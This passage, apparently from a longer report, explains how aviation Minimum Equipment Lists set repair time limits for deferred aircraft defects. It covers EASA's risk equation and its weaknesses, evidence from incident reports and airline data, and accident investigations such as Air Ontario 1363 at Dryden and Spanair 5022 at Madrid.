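If PF meets the objective, the manufacturer does not have to calculate a time limit. If PF lies between the objective and the ceiling, the manufacturer must calculate one and review the item with EASA, which expects only a limited number of such cases. If PF exceeds the ceiling, the item should not be on the list. If an item affects several failure conditions, the shortest calculated time limit applies.

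The exemption below the objective is a shortcut. At a PF of 10⁻⁸, the fleet could spend up to 10% of its time without the item and still meet the target, and few items are broken that often. But an item that fails every 1,000 flight hours and then waits 140 hours for repair would be out of action more than 10% of the time. It would exceed the fleet target, but the exemption means nobody would have to do the calculation that shows this.

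### A worked example

Suppose an item fails once in 10,000 flight hours, so FR is 10⁻⁴. While it is broken, the probability of a catastrophic condition is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. This misses the objective but is under the ceiling, so the manufacturer needs a time limit:

T ≤ 10⁻⁹ / (5 × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁴) = 200 flight hours

An MEL normally counts in days, so the manufacturer has to convert the hours. EASA asks for the result to be rounded down to a standard category, using the highest daily use of the aircraft. If the busiest aircraft of the type fly 14 hours a day, the intervals compare with the limit as follows:

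| Repair interval | Days | Flight hours at 14 a day | Within 200 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category B | 3 | 42 | Yes |
| Category B, extended once | 6 | 84 | Yes |
| Category C | 10 | 140 | Yes |
| Category C, extended once | 20 | 280 | No |

Category C appears safe only if the airline does not extend the repair interval. EASA expects the calculation to include any extension that the list permits, so the manufacturer would have to choose category B or write ten days into a category A entry, which has no standard extension. The day of discovery does not count toward the interval and can add several hours of flying, but the margin here is large enough to cover them.

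Transport Canada suggested converting calculated intervals to the standard categories. In its example, a limit of 80 hours on an aircraft that flies ten hours a day equals eight days, which rounds down to category B. It proposed using projected or average daily flying hours, but EASA's text now specifies the maximum, which is safer because the busiest aircraft use up their hours first. A calculated interval also cannot be longer than category C.

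### Average risk and the risk on one flight

The Dutch aviation authority found the equation perverse because it gives more reliable items longer limits. If two items both leave PF at 10⁻⁷, but one fails every 10,000 hours and the other every 100,000, their limits are 100 and 1,000 flight hours. Each flight is equally dangerous whichever item is inoperative, but an aircraft may fly ten times as long without the more reliable one, at least until the category C cap applies.

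The Dutch also argued that modern designs have less margin. If one part is very reliable, its backup can be less reliable and the system can still reach 10⁻⁹. EASA replied that a more reliable part would be broken less often, so the average risk would remain acceptable.

Both sides are right, but about different quantities. The Federal Register (2006) notice that created the American working group called them average risk and specific risk, and the group later defined specific risk as "the risk on a given flight due to a particular condition". EASA's equation controls only the average. The ceiling limits specific risk and so deals with the worst form of the Dutch problem. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours and the equipment behind it fails once in 10,000, the chance of both failing in a one-hour flight is roughly 10⁻⁹. With the part already inoperative, PF would be 10⁻⁴, a thousand times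 the ceiling.

The objection still applies below the ceiling. Passengers on an aircraft with a PF of 10⁻⁷ face 100 times the risk that the design target allows, and the average is acceptable only because it includes all the flights on which the item works. The absolute risk is still very small, at one in five million on a two-hour flight.

Transport Canada also worried that the 10⁻⁷ ceiling would lead manufacturers to design aircraft with less redundancy. Regulators had previously accepted 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic conditions, but nobody had yet used 10⁻⁷ for a master list. Transport Canada wanted any manufacturer that used the looser figure to show that it had exhausted the four ordinary means of restoring safety and could not meet 10⁻⁸ without undue hardship. EASA thought its text already made 10⁻⁸ the objective and did not add the hardship test. How strict the ceiling is in practice therefore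 depends on how EASA interprets "a limited number of items".

### Hidden failures

Engineers call a failure latent when it produces no warning. Backup equipment is particularly prone to latent failures because crews seldom use it. An aircraft that appears to be two failures from a catastrophe may be only one away, because one of the two has already happened.

The size of the effect depends on how often someone checks. If a backup fails at a rate of r per flight hour and mechanics test it every t flight hours, the average chance that it is already broken is about r × t / 2. For a backup that fails once in 100,000 flight hours, testing every two hours gives a chance of one in 100,000. Testing every 1,000 hours gives a chance of one in 200, which is 500 times as high.

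EASA therefore asks manufacturers to pay particular attention to any entry that leaves the aircraft two failures from a catastrophe if one of those failures could stay hidden for more than one flight. Manufacturers should avoid such combinations where practical, for instance by requiring a check before each flight as part of the entry. If they cannot, they must report the combinations to EASA for review. A proviso that the backup be "operative" is not enough, because it does not require anyone to check that it works.

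The American working group disagreed more about hidden failures than about any other subject. In its 2010 letter to the FAA, which accompanies the Federal Register notice, the committee reported seven dissenting opinions on hidden failures and none on master lists. The two subjects are hard to separate, since the risk of flying with a broken item depends on whether its backup works.

### Several broken items at once

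EASA's one firm rule about combinations is that an operator may not defer two items at the same time if the manufacturer relied on one to justify the entry for the other. For example, EASA allows an aircraft tracking system to be broken for ten days because it does not affect the safe conduct of the flight. But tracking could help rescuers find survivors, so at least one automatic emergency locator transmitter must work in the meantime.

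For all other combinations, the manufacturer must take cumulative effects into account only "as far as practicable". Checking every combination is hardly possible, because a list of 200 items has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three, even without considering the weather or the route. The operator has to judge any combinations the list doesn't cover.

This also affects the calculated limits, because the manufacturer works out PF for an aircraft with one item broken. If a second deferred item protects against the same accident, PF is higher than the manufacturer calculated and the time limit is too long. The equation doesn't adjust for this, so the operator's staff have to notice that the two defects are related, possibly without access to the fault tree.

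Master lists for newer aircraft can list cockpit messages instead of parts. One message may cover several faults, so EASA, at Transport Canada's suggestion, asked manufacturers to consider every failure that could trigger the message and to base any calculation on the worst of them.

### Engine controls

Electronic engine controls, the computers that regulate an engine's fuel and thrust, have their own system, called time-limited dispatch. They normally have duplicate channels. When one channel develops a fault, the engine may run as usual, but another fault could leave the pilot unable to control its thrust.

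The engine manufacturer must show that the rates of lost thrust control and hazardous engine failures remain acceptable if aircraft fly with particular faults for a specified time. The regulator then approves the faults together with their time limits, which are short for some faults and long for others. An aircraft may not depart if a critical function is completely lost.

The aircraft manufacturer can use these times in its master list, but EASA then wants the entries in category A, with no extension possible. The engine approval depends on the calculated time, so an airline that added ten days because a part was late would be flying with the fault for longer than the analysis covers. Someone reading the list can also see that the limit is fixed.

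The aircraft manufacturer must still assess reduced performance, which the engine analysis does not normally cover. A fault that makes an engine burn more fuel may not affect thrust control, but on a long ocean crossing it could reduce how far the aircraft can fly to reach an alternative airport. EASA's 2025 revision also clarified that engine manufacturers may list faults that do not affect how often thrust control is lost in a part of their report that the regulator has not approved. An airline should therefore not assume that the regulator has approved every time limit in the report.

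### What the calculation assumes

The equation multiplies three numbers, so the result is only as reliable as the least reliable of them. PF is the most likely to be wrong, because calculating it usually means assuming that the remaining equipment fails independently of the item that has already broken. But two units may share a power supply or a design flaw, or a mechanic may have made the same mistake on both.

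Even a rare common cause has a large effect. In the worked example, PF was 5 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose that in one of every thousand deferrals, whatever broke the item also damaged its backup equipment, raising PF for that aircraft to 10⁻⁴. The average PF then rises to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is over the ceiling, so an item that seemed safe to defer for several days should not be on the list.

Finding the cause of a fault before deferring it would reduce this danger. In its comments on the draft, the Dutch association of aviation technicians argued for requiring this. EASA did not require it, which saves time at the gate but makes a shared cause easier to miss.

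The failure rate FR is also an estimate, and a new type of aircraft has little service experience to base it on. An error in FR causes an error in the time limit. If the item in the example failed every 5,000 hours instead of every 10,000, the limit would fall from 200 flight hours to 100, and even an unextended category C interval would be too long. The standard categories provide some protection against such errors. If the manufacturer had chosen category B, the interval would still be 16 hours below the new limit after a full extension.

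Using T assumes that the repair works. If a defect keeps coming back, that aircraft spends far more of its time in the weaker state than the fleet average suggests. The equation also leaves out the chance that a mechanic deactivates the wrong unit or a crew forgets a restriction.

Some of the errors make the calculation too cautious. T is the longest time allowed, and many operators will repair an item sooner. Other errors make it too lenient. The equation treats each item separately and allows each the full 10⁻⁹. If five listed items all protected against the same catastrophe and each reached its limit, their combined contribution could be five times the target. EASA's restriction to a limited number of items makes this unlikely, but the equation does not prevent it.

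### Where judgement replaces numbers

The American manufacturer Cessna told EASA in 2011 that older aircraft types might lack the safety models and data for a probability analysis, and that producing them for a master list would cost too much. In 2020 EASA introduced an alternative to this analysis for simple, conventional systems on aircraft not certified under the modern rules for large aeroplanes and helicopters. The manufacturer may rely on "experienced engineering judgement", supported by the system's redundancy, the separation between its channels and its reliability in service.

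This method largely consists of counting failures. For a catastrophic condition, the manufacturer may in some cases need to show only that, after the item is lost, at least two independent failures or outside events would have to occur before the condition arose. If exactly two would be enough, the item normally belongs in category B or a stricter one. Category C is acceptable if the broken item does not reduce the safety margin. EASA also says that no single failure should be catastrophic in any configuration the list allows. On this point the judgement-based method is stricter than the numerical one, which allows exceptions.

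EASA lets manufacturers cite earlier approvals of the same item on a different aircraft type, but says that such an approval does not by itself show an acceptable level of safety. Manufacturers also have to compare how the systems work and what kind of flying the aircraft do.

Regulators also use judgement to set the repair interval for most ordinary items. EASA gave airlines ten days to repair the underwater beacon that helps searchers find wreckage, because the beacon is useful only after an accident in deep, remote water and does not affect anyone's survival. In the 2025 revision, EASA cut the limit for the airborne collision avoidance system from ten days to three (category B). It says it made this change to harmonise with FAA policy and mentions no new calculation.

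Several commenters on the draft rules said the intervals had always worked this way. They argued that regulators had introduced them to make airlines carry out repairs within a reasonable time, and had never meant them as limits on what was safe. Airbus asked why an operator should get only one extension when a longer delay was often harmless. Airbus and Dassault also wanted a new category between ten and 120 days, because they were using category A for items that suited neither interval. EASA declined, mainly to stay in line with other regulators. It accepted that an aircraft might be safe to fly for more than twice the normal interval, but said this was outside the MEL system and needed another kind of approval.

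The commenters were right about many items, but the worked example shows they were wrong about some. A ten-day limit may be a convention with plenty of safety margin, or it may be close to the point at which the fleet would miss its safety target. The list marks both with the letter C, so a maintenance controller deciding whether to request an extension cannot tell them apart from the entry.

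## What incident reports and airline data show about everyday use

The safety case for a deferral depends partly on people picking the right entry, carrying out its conditions and getting the repair done on time. Airlines' tracking records could show how often people do this, but airlines rarely publish them. Outsiders rely on official investigations, voluntary reports from pilots and mechanics, and a few figures from manufacturers and consultants.

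### What investigators find

Obadimu, Karanikas and Kourousi, in *Aircraft Minimum Equipment List*, summarise their review of safety investigation reports on events that involved an MEL. They sorted the events into four groups:

| Type of event | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Dispatch against the MEL's requirements | 50% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete MEL | 21% |
| Operation without an approved MEL | 17% |
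| Human error or poor decisions in applying or managing the MEL | 12% |

These percentages could come from as few as 24 events, split 12, 5, 4 and 3. If the sample was that small, moving one event from one group to another would change each of those two groups' shares by about four percentage points.

The groups also overlap, because some describe what happened and others describe why. An aircraft might leave with a prohibited defect because the MEL was unclear, a mechanic misread it, or a manager chose to ignore it. People may therefore have caused more than the 12% of events classed as human error, and the 50% doesn't show how many of the unlawful flights were deliberate.

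The table divides known failures into groups. It doesn't measure how common failures are, so it also doesn't show that half of all deferrals break the rules. Suppose airlines defer 100,000 defects in a period and investigators find 12 unlawful dispatches. The true rate of unlawful dispatches could be 0.012%, if those 12 were the only ones, or 5%, if there were 5,000 and only about one in 400 led to an investigation.

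Obadimu and colleagues also reviewed earlier literature and found that a type rating, the qualification to fly or maintain a particular aircraft model, does not guarantee that its holder will interpret that model's MEL correctly. They recommend specific training in MEL compliance and some prior experience of airworthiness work.

### What mechanics report

Investigators rarely look into a missed check that did no harm, but the mechanic who missed it can report it voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's *Maintenance Reports* (2008) contains 50 reports from maintenance staff, at least three of which concern an MEL.

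In one incident report, a Boeing 737 crew wrote that the oxygen gauge dipped when they tested a mask. The mechanic found that the cockpit indicator read 1,500 pounds per square inch while the gauge on the bottle read 1,000. He decided that the indicator was wrong and deferred it under the MEL. The crew had seen something like this before and were worried about the valve on the bottle. The mechanic then opened and closed the valve several times, after which the two readings agreed, and he removed the deferral. He had probably deferred the wrong item, and he checked the valve only because the crew were sceptical.

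The other two reports are about missed steps. In one, a Boeing 767 left without the visual check of hydraulic fluid that its MEL required. In the other, mechanics working on an Airbus A319 closed a deferral without following the special procedure for reactivating an engine valve, and the aircraft went back into service. The A319 report shows that a deferral can go wrong at the end as well as at the start, because someone has to undo what the mechanic did to make the broken item safe.

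In a more recent case, a deferral created a danger outside the aircraft. NASA's *Aviation Maintenance Heroes* (2026) includes a report from a mechanic whose team had deferred repair of the generator on an Airbus A320's auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. The MEL entry required the crew to keep a main engine running at the gate until ground staff had connected external power. When the aircraft stopped, a ramp worker started to walk into the danger area near the running engine, and the mechanic's colleague called out to stop him. The mechanic blamed high staff turnover and wanted ground crews briefed before such aircraft arrived. The procedure may have been safe for the people on board, but it also relied on ramp workers who might not have known about the deferral.

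Larger studies of maintenance errors give a better idea of which kinds are common, although they are not specific to MELs. *Identifying Human Factors Issues in Aircraft Maintenance Operations* (Veinott, Kanki and Shafto, 1995) coded 95 reports that NASA received between 1986 and 1992 for the type of error, the contributing factors, and the effect on the aircraft and the flight. Procedural errors were the most common type, at 48.4%. In 51.6% of cases, mechanics corrected the error after the aircraft had landed at its destination, and in another 29.5% the crew had to stop on the way. So about four in five of the reported errors got past the checks before departure. The share among all errors may be lower, because a mechanic who fixes a mistake at the gate has less reason to report it.

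The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) surveyed licensed maintenance engineers, who described 610 occurrences that could have endangered an aircraft or a worker. Memory lapses and procedural shortcuts were the most common human errors, and time pressure was among the contributing factors that engineers listed most often. Most occurrences had minor consequences.

### Why voluntary reports give no error rate

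NASA warns that its reports are not a random sample. For example, it receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, and does not know whether these are more than half of all such events or a small fraction. The number of reports is only a minimum. If 881 people report an error in a year, it happened at least 881 times, unless some of the reports are mistaken.

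Some groups also report much more than others. In March 2026, NASA received 10,711 reports, of which 5,584 came from airline and air taxi pilots and 272 (about 2.5%) from mechanics. An MEL error that a pilot can see, such as a missing placard, probably has a better chance of reaching the database than one behind a panel.

Readers also cannot check the details. NASA sometimes calls the reporter for more information, but it does not investigate, and it removes the names of people and companies. Removing names protects people who admit mistakes, which is presumably why many of them report at all, but it also means nobody can tell whether ten reports come from ten airlines or one. A British database of maintenance errors had a similar weakness. The CAA acknowledged that only a limited number of maintenance organisations contributed to it.

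A rise in reports is equally hard to interpret, because mechanics may be making more mistakes or a campaign may have persuaded more of them to file reports. To calculate an error rate, someone would have to take a random sample of an airline's deferrals and check each against its MEL entry, the maintenance record and, if possible, the aircraft.

### Why people misread the list

For *Situational Awareness for MELs*, Pierobon (2013) interviewed specialists about why crews and mechanics misinterpret entries. One reason is lack of practice. In business aviation, people typically consult the MEL less than once a month for each aircraft, and pilots usually learn to interpret it in a familiarisation session of about an hour. Airline staff use their lists more often, so this reason probably applies less to them.

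One company, Jet Aviation Business Jets, does not let its crews make a technical log entry until they have consulted its airworthiness office. Its technical director said that most crew members knew too little about airworthiness management. The policy should prevent some misreadings, but a slow consultation could delay the log entry that starts the repair interval. The policy also gives the company a chance to influence what the pilot writes.

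Unclear documents are another cause. David Burk, a consultant, told Pierobon that the guidance on format often conflicted, and that some master lists described as having five columns had six. He also said that companies often gave the job of writing an MEL to someone who had many other duties and no training in it. Some specialists wanted regulators to impose one layout. Giovanni Cima of EASA disagreed, because manufacturers' master lists come in different formats, and an operator converting one to a standard layout could introduce mistakes. A standard layout would help most where people move between aircraft types, while copying errors would matter most at small operators without specialist staff. It isn't clear from Pierobon's interviews which problem is larger.

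Even a clear list takes time to search. *A decision support framework and prototype for aircraft dispatch assessment* (Koornneef, Verhagen and Curran, 2020) describes how a technician handles an unexpected fault on an arriving aircraft. The MEL and the troubleshooting manual each contain thousands of tasks. On a short-haul aircraft such as an A320 or a Boeing 737, the technician typically has no more than 30 minutes to find the options, choose one and finish the work. Earlier research cited in the paper found that technicians spend up to 30% of their time looking for information.

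Koornneef and colleagues built a mobile tool that finds the relevant documents, and tested it once in an experiment and once in a working operation. It saved significant time, and there was some qualitative evidence that it made technicians more willing to consult the documentation. If slow searches are one reason technicians take shortcuts, a faster search might prevent more errors than another warning to follow procedures.

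### When a correct deferral still goes wrong

Airbus' *Closing MEL Items* (2024) describes an incident in which everyone apparently followed the MEL. Airliners pressurise their cabins with bleed air, which is compressed air taken from the engines. An Airbus A330 took off with the bleed air supply from engine 1 inoperative. As the MEL entry required, the crew had opened the valve that lets one engine supply both sides of the aircraft, and the APU was available as another source of air.

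At 39,000 feet, the supply from engine 2 failed too. The crew reset it, but it failed again 20 seconds later and a second reset did not work. They asked air traffic control for a descent to 10,000 feet. Cabin pressure then fell far enough to trigger a warning, so the crew put on their oxygen masks and made an emergency descent. The passengers' masks dropped during the descent. At 19,000 feet the crew started the APU and used its air. They reset the engine 2 supply at 10,000 feet, diverted to another airport and landed without further trouble.

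Airbus considers that the flight kept an acceptable margin of safety. The MEL entry had accounted for this second failure and included a note that the passengers' masks were likely to drop if it happened above 37,400 feet. The incident supports Airbus's view that the conditions worked, though one safe landing is weak evidence of how large the margin was. It also shows that regulators can consider a margin acceptable even if the flight may end in an emergency descent, as long as the crew can handle it and nobody is likely to die.

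This event fits none of the four groups used by Obadimu and colleagues, because nobody broke the MEL and the list was not at fault. Studies that cover only misuse will therefore miss part of the risk, which depends on how many aircraft fly with open defects and for how long.

### How many defects aircraft carry

Little public data exists on the everyday use of minimum equipment lists. *The Role of the Minimum Equipment List in Improving Aircraft Operational Safety* (Putri, Devi and colleagues, December 2025) is a literature review and does not measure deferrals at an airline.

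The available evidence suggests that the number of deferrals has risen. In 2024, Airbus reported more requests for extensions, more departures with several open items and more wrongly applied entries. It blamed pressure to fly, shortages of parts and a lack of qualified mechanics. BCG, a consultancy, found significantly more open deferrals at many of the airlines it studied, with what it calls two-day deferrals up by 40% to 60% during critical periods. Neither says how many deferrals an average aircraft carries. BCG sells advice on improving airline maintenance, so it has an interest in describing a serious problem. Airbus, however, has less reason to exaggerate defects in its own aircraft.

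Evidence on how many deferred defects each aircraft carries is mostly anecdotal. On a pilots' forum, JulesWinfield, tnkrdrvr and Elevation (2026) compared the deferrals they saw at work. One usually found two or three on an aircraft but had recently flown one with 13, including nonessential items and missing external parts. Another said ten was common at his company. Some of these were trivial, such as broken locks, but many affected the autopilot, fuel or pneumatic systems. The pilots are anonymous, and people are more likely to post about an aircraft with many deferrals than an ordinary one.

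If the numbers are even roughly right, some crews have many combinations of defects to judge. Three open items make three pairs, and ten make 45.

The count can rise because defects stay open longer, even if equipment is not breaking more often. In a steady state, the average number of open defects equals the rate of new deferrals multiplied by the average time each one stays open. An aircraft that gets a new deferral every five days and clears each in ten days carries two on average. If parts shortages double the repair time to 20 days, it carries four. Most of the reasons Airbus gives would raise the count in this way.

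A sudden shortage of mechanics should also increase the number of deferred items. Minnesota Public Radio (2005) reported that when Northwest Airlines' mechanics went on strike in August 2005, the union representing government safety inspectors said the airline had built up almost three times its normal level of deferred items in five days. The union was disputing the FAA's favourable account of the airline at the time, but its claim is plausible because defects accumulate quickly when mechanics leave.

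### Why punctuality figures don't help

IATA's *Maintenance Cost data eXchange (MCX)* (2026) reports that 98.86% of departures across 28 airlines and 2,703 aircraft left without a significant technical delay or cancellation, a measure known as dispatch reliability. Based on IATA's figures for costs and daily use, the average aircraft in the group made about 3.7 flights a day, so a technical problem significantly delayed or cancelled one of its flights roughly every 24 days.

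In dispatch reliability figures, an aircraft that leaves on time with ten deferred defects counts as a success. An airline could improve its figure by repairing faults faster or by deferring more of them, and the figure alone would not show which it had done.

### Lawful ways to keep a defect open

The number of extensions is also an incomplete measure of how long equipment stays broken, because operators have other options. Ferran (2025), an Airbus specialist, explains several of them in *Beyond MMEL*, a presentation to a workshop in Dakar.

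An operator may switch from one set of conditions to another within the same MEL item. In Ferran's example, an airline with a short turnaround defers an APU generator under a row that allows ten days for repair. If it can't finish the repair within 20 days, the original interval plus one extension, it deactivates or removes the generator and moves to a row that allows 120 days. The count still runs from the original discovery, so the airline gains at most 100 days. The stricter condition may justify the longer limit, but someone who read only the first row would think the generator had to be working within 20 days.

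An operator can also swap two identical units if the faulty one would do less harm in the other position. Airbus allows this only after troubleshooting has confirmed which unit is faulty. An airline might do this to regain permission for long flights over water or to avoid grounding the aircraft, though the number of broken units stays the same.

If those options run out, the operator of an Airbus aircraft can pay the manufacturer for a temporary deviation from the European master list. Airbus must do a safety analysis for that particular aircraft and can add restrictions. It approves the deviation under powers delegated by EASA, and the operator also needs permission from its national authority. A deviation can provide a second extension or cover an item that the master list does not allow to be broken. Airbus says these deviations should be exceptional, but that requests for them rose significantly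 every year from 2021.

Airlines also flew much more in 2023 than in 2021 as travel recovered from the pandemic, so requests would probably have risen even if each flight was no more likely to need one. A rate per thousand flights would show whether operators now rely more heavily on deviations, but Airbus gives only the trend.

### Weighing delay against safety

Koornneef and colleagues assume that every maintenance option in the documentation is safe as long as technicians follow the procedures. Their decision tool then compares the options on matters such as time and the past success of similar repairs. This suits a technician who has half an hour to spare and cannot redo the manufacturer's analysis. It also means that the tool treats an aircraft's tenth deferral as just as safe as its first.

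Sachon and Paté-Cornell (2000), in *Delays and safety in airline maintenance*, tried to measure both sides of the trade-off. They used an influence diagram, which links decisions and uncertain events to their outcomes and gives each link a probability. The first of the model's three parts contains management decisions, such as how well qualified the mechanics should be. The second calculates how those decisions affect delays on the ground, and the third calculates how they affect maintenance quality and risk in flight.

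The study applied its model to the devices on the leading edge of a passenger jet's wing, using real airline data altered for confidentiality. The risk of an accident from poor maintenance of these devices was extremely small, but not zero. According to the study, these devices are not among the most safety-critical parts of an aircraft, and the trade-off might be sharper for other systems.

A rough calculation supports them. Koornneef and colleagues cite an estimate that technical problems delay 5.8% of European flights, at a cost of €2.8 billion a year. With about ten million flights a year, that is around €4,800 for each delayed flight. IATA's figures imply a much lower share of flights delayed by technical problems, probably because they leave out short delays.

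Suppose an airline defers an item at EASA's ceiling, where the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Over ten days of flying 14 hours a day, the total chance is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If a catastrophe costs €1 billion in lives and property, the expected loss is €14,000, so the deferral would have to prevent about three average delays to be worth the risk. For an item with a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, the expected loss over the same ten days is €14, and preventing even a short delay would be worth more.

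## Accidents in which a deferred defect played a part

Accident investigations are more useful than average costs and risks for explaining how a deferral can help cause a crash, because they reconstruct a single flight from recordings, maintenance records and witness accounts. The table lists five flights that took off with inoperative equipment.

| Flight | Deaths | Defect | Did the MEL allow the flight? |
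|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada 143, Gimli, 1983 | 0 | Blank fuel gauges | No |
| Air Ontario 1363, Dryden, 1989 | 24 | Auxiliary power unit out of use | Yes, as far as this defect was concerned |
| TAM 3054, São Paulo, 2007 | 199 | One thrust reverser locked out | Yes |
| Spanair 5022, Madrid, 2008 | 154 | Probe heater running on the ground | No, staff misapplied the list |
| Voepass 2283, Vinhedo, 2024 | 62 | Ten deferred items and an unrecorded de-icing fault | No |

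The deferred defect, or the way people handled it, affected some other part of the flight, a different one in each accident. No deferred defect brought down any of these aircraft by itself.

### Dryden: a margin lost at another airport

Air Ontario flight 1363 crashed just after take-off from Dryden, in north-western Ontario, on 10 March 1989. The aircraft, a small twin-engined Fokker F-28 jet, had snow and ice on its wings. Justice Virgil Moshansky, who led the public inquiry, examines the role of the aircraft's auxiliary power unit (APU) in *The F-28 Program* (1992). The airline had deferred repairing the APU the day before the crash.

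On an F-28, the APU supplies the compressed air that starts the main engines. Without a working APU, the crew needs an air cart, a bottle of compressed air, or hoses from another aircraft with its engines running. Dryden had nothing suitable for an F-28, so one engine had to keep running throughout the stop.

The weather made this much more awkward, because the flight needed a more distant alternate airport than usual and so had to refuel at Dryden with an engine running. Snow then fell while the aircraft was on the ground. An Air Ontario memorandum prohibited de-icing an F-28 with its main engines running, but it was not widely circulated and the pilots may not have seen it. If Captain George Morwood had stopped both engines, the aircraft would probably have been stuck until someone brought starting equipment from another airport. He took off without de-icing. A surviving flight attendant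 gave evidence about the state of the wing during take-off, and Moshansky found this evidence consistent with a phone call recorded about an hour after the crash.

The lack of a working APU also made it harder to abandon a take-off. On a slippery runway, an F-28 pilot who could not stop in time would shut down both main engines, because even at idle they push the aircraft forward. The APU's generator would then power the anti-skid brakes. Without it, the crew would have had to either keep an engine running or brake without anti-skid.

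The airline's MEL allowed the APU to be inoperative if its functions were "not required for ground or flight operation". This general wording resembles the provisos that the FAA now refuses to accept from operators. If the APU could not supply electricity, the crew also had to check before each flight that either main generator could take over the other's load. The list did not bar flights to airports without starting equipment. At Dryden, the crew did not need the APU as long as an engine kept running, but needed it once the wings had to be de-iced.

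The operator had to add such a restriction itself, because a master list cannot account for which airports have an air cart. The MELs of Air Canada, Air Ontario's parent company, already barred aircraft with an inoperative APU from going to airports without starting equipment.

Air Ontario had considered buying a starting unit for Dryden, for about $60,000 to $70,000, but decided against it. Its chief operating officer explained that the aircraft had an APU and would be on the ground there only briefly. Deferring the APU removed the main reason for thinking Dryden could do without a starting unit. He also said that aircraft without a working APU would skip Dryden in extreme weather, but nobody had written this down, and the director of flight operations did not know of such a policy. The director said he had often wondered what he would have done in the captain's position.

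Moshansky concluded that the accident might not have happened if Dryden had engine-starting equipment and everything else had been the same. He recommended that Canada let airlines defer an APU repair only if every airport on the aircraft's route had equipment to start the engines.

### What people at Air Ontario knew

On 9 March, after several days of low pressure, mechanics in Toronto got the APU to produce enough air to start the engines. Later that day, the APU's fire-detection system failed a test. A mechanic tightened a loose wire, but that did not help. Tracing the fault could have taken hours, and the aircraft had already missed several departures, so he and two colleagues decided to defer the repair.

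They mistakenly used the MEL entry for the APU's fire-extinguishing system. The MEL had no entry for fire detection, and all three later agreed that the entry for the APU as a whole would have been correct. The entry they used did not require the generator check, but the captain who flew the aircraft out of Toronto noticed the omission and did the check before every flight.

The fire-extinguishing entry, however, allowed the crew to start the engines with the APU if ground staff watched it and no passengers were on board. The captain used it this way in Toronto. But the mechanic had put a placard marked "INOP" on the APU's controls, and the airline's operations staff told later crews that the unit was unserviceable. Morwood did not try to use it. Moshansky thought Morwood would have had good reason to use it for refuelling and de-icing at Dryden if he had believed he could do so under the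 entry's conditions. The APU could probably have restarted the engines, but it may have stayed off because of how staff had labelled and described it.

The inspector responsible for the deferral thought Dryden had starting equipment. The operations manager on duty that evening knew it did not, but believed mechanics in Winnipeg might repair the APU overnight. The engineer on duty in Winnipeg saw the log entry and took no action, because his station did not normally repair deferred defects.

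The next morning, another operations manager arranged starting equipment at the other stops and sent word that an engine would stay running at Dryden. He expected freezing rain there only later in the day. At 10:02 a.m., forecasters issued an amended forecast that included light freezing rain at Dryden. The aircraft did not leave Thunder Bay, its last stop before Dryden, until 11:55. The manager did not remember seeing the new forecast, and testified that he would have planned to skip Dryden if he had seen it.

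The safety of the deferral therefore depended on how well the airline checked the weather before each flight. These checks are part of operational control, the planning and monitoring of flights by staff on the ground. According to Moshansky (1992), operational control is meant to prevent this situation, in which an F-28 without a working APU flies to an airport that has no ground support and where freezing rain is forecast.

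At the time of the accident, Canada had no specific limits on how long a repair could be deferred. It introduced them afterwards, and Moshansky supported the change. But the standard intervals would not have prevented this crash, which happened the day after the deferral. A limit on where the aircraft could fly would have been more useful.

### Six months without an approved list

Air Ontario flew its F-28s commercially from June to December 1988 without an approved MEL. This was legal as long as all essential equipment worked on every flight. Moshansky thought that meeting this condition was practically impossible for an old aircraft that had spent two years in storage, and that both the airline and the regulator should have realised it.

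Staff invented their own ways of deferring repairs. Mechanics used a list of "allowable deficiencies" that the manufacturer had withdrawn in 1983. Pilots consulted the MEL of Piedmont, an American airline whose manual they had. Some pilots also wrote defects on loose notes and passed them from crew to crew during the day, so that an entry in the official log would not ground the aircraft. The last crew often copied the defects into the log in the evening. The manager of the F-28 project took part in this, which may have made other pilots less willing to complain. One of them told the inquiry that the main reason was that they wanted the new jet service to succeed.

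Formal approval of the MEL took 16 months. The airline submitted a poor first draft in February 1988 and did not submit another until September. An official gave verbal approval in December while a colleague was still asking for changes. Formal approval came in June 1989, the month Air Ontario stopped flying the F-28. At least seven officials had been able to comment on the list, yet it contained no restriction for airports like Dryden. Moshansky thought four competent people could have settled it in one meeting.

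He did not accept the delay as an excuse for the pilots' practices, but he thought it had helped to cause them. He recommended that regulators not let an airline put such an aircraft into service until it had an approved list, and that pilots, mechanics and dispatchers be trained to use the list.

The confusion continued after the list was approved. On the morning of the accident, the flight attendants found that the emergency exit lights above two doors did not work. One of them told Morwood, who said "Oh God more snags" and reached for a book that her colleague believed was the MEL. The list had no entry for these lights, so they had to be working for the aircraft to fly, but it flew anyway. The lights had no known role in the crash, but their failure meant that the flight was probably unlawful, even though the list permitted the APU to be out of use.

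### Madrid: a symptom treated as the fault

On 20 August 2008, the crew of a Spanair McDonnell Douglas MD-82 taxied out at Madrid and noticed an unusually high reading from the ram air temperature probe, which measures outside air temperature. The probe has a heater to keep ice off it in flight. The heater should be off on the ground, but it was running.

The crew returned to the parking area. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, two technicians confirmed that the heater's circuit was live. They and the pilots considered and rejected cooling the probe with dry ice. A technician then consulted the MEL and found an entry that seemed to allow the flight. The technicians disconnected the heater's circuit breaker, which stopped the overheating, and released the aircraft without finding out why the heater had been on. A replacement aircraft was available, but the crew had chosen to wait for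 the technicians' verdict.

After about an hour's delay, the aircraft taxied out again. AeroSafety World (2011), the Foundation's magazine, reports that the pilots skipped critical checklist items and did not extend the flaps and slats, which give the wing the extra lift it needs at low speed. A warning should have sounded when they began the take-off with the flaps and slats retracted, but it did not. The pilots lost control of the aircraft during departure, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

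On an MD-82, the probe heater and the take-off warning both relied on R2-5, one of the electrical relays that switch systems between their ground and flight settings. If R2-5 stayed in the flight setting while the aircraft was on the ground, the heater would run and the warning would stay silent. On this explanation, the fault that heated the probe had also disabled the warning, and disconnecting the heater did not fix it.

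Investigators found that Spanair's staff had applied the MEL incorrectly but could not link the mistake to the accident, according to the summary *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*. The warning might have failed for some other reason. Even if the relay caused the failure, the pilots could have prevented the accident by extending the flaps.

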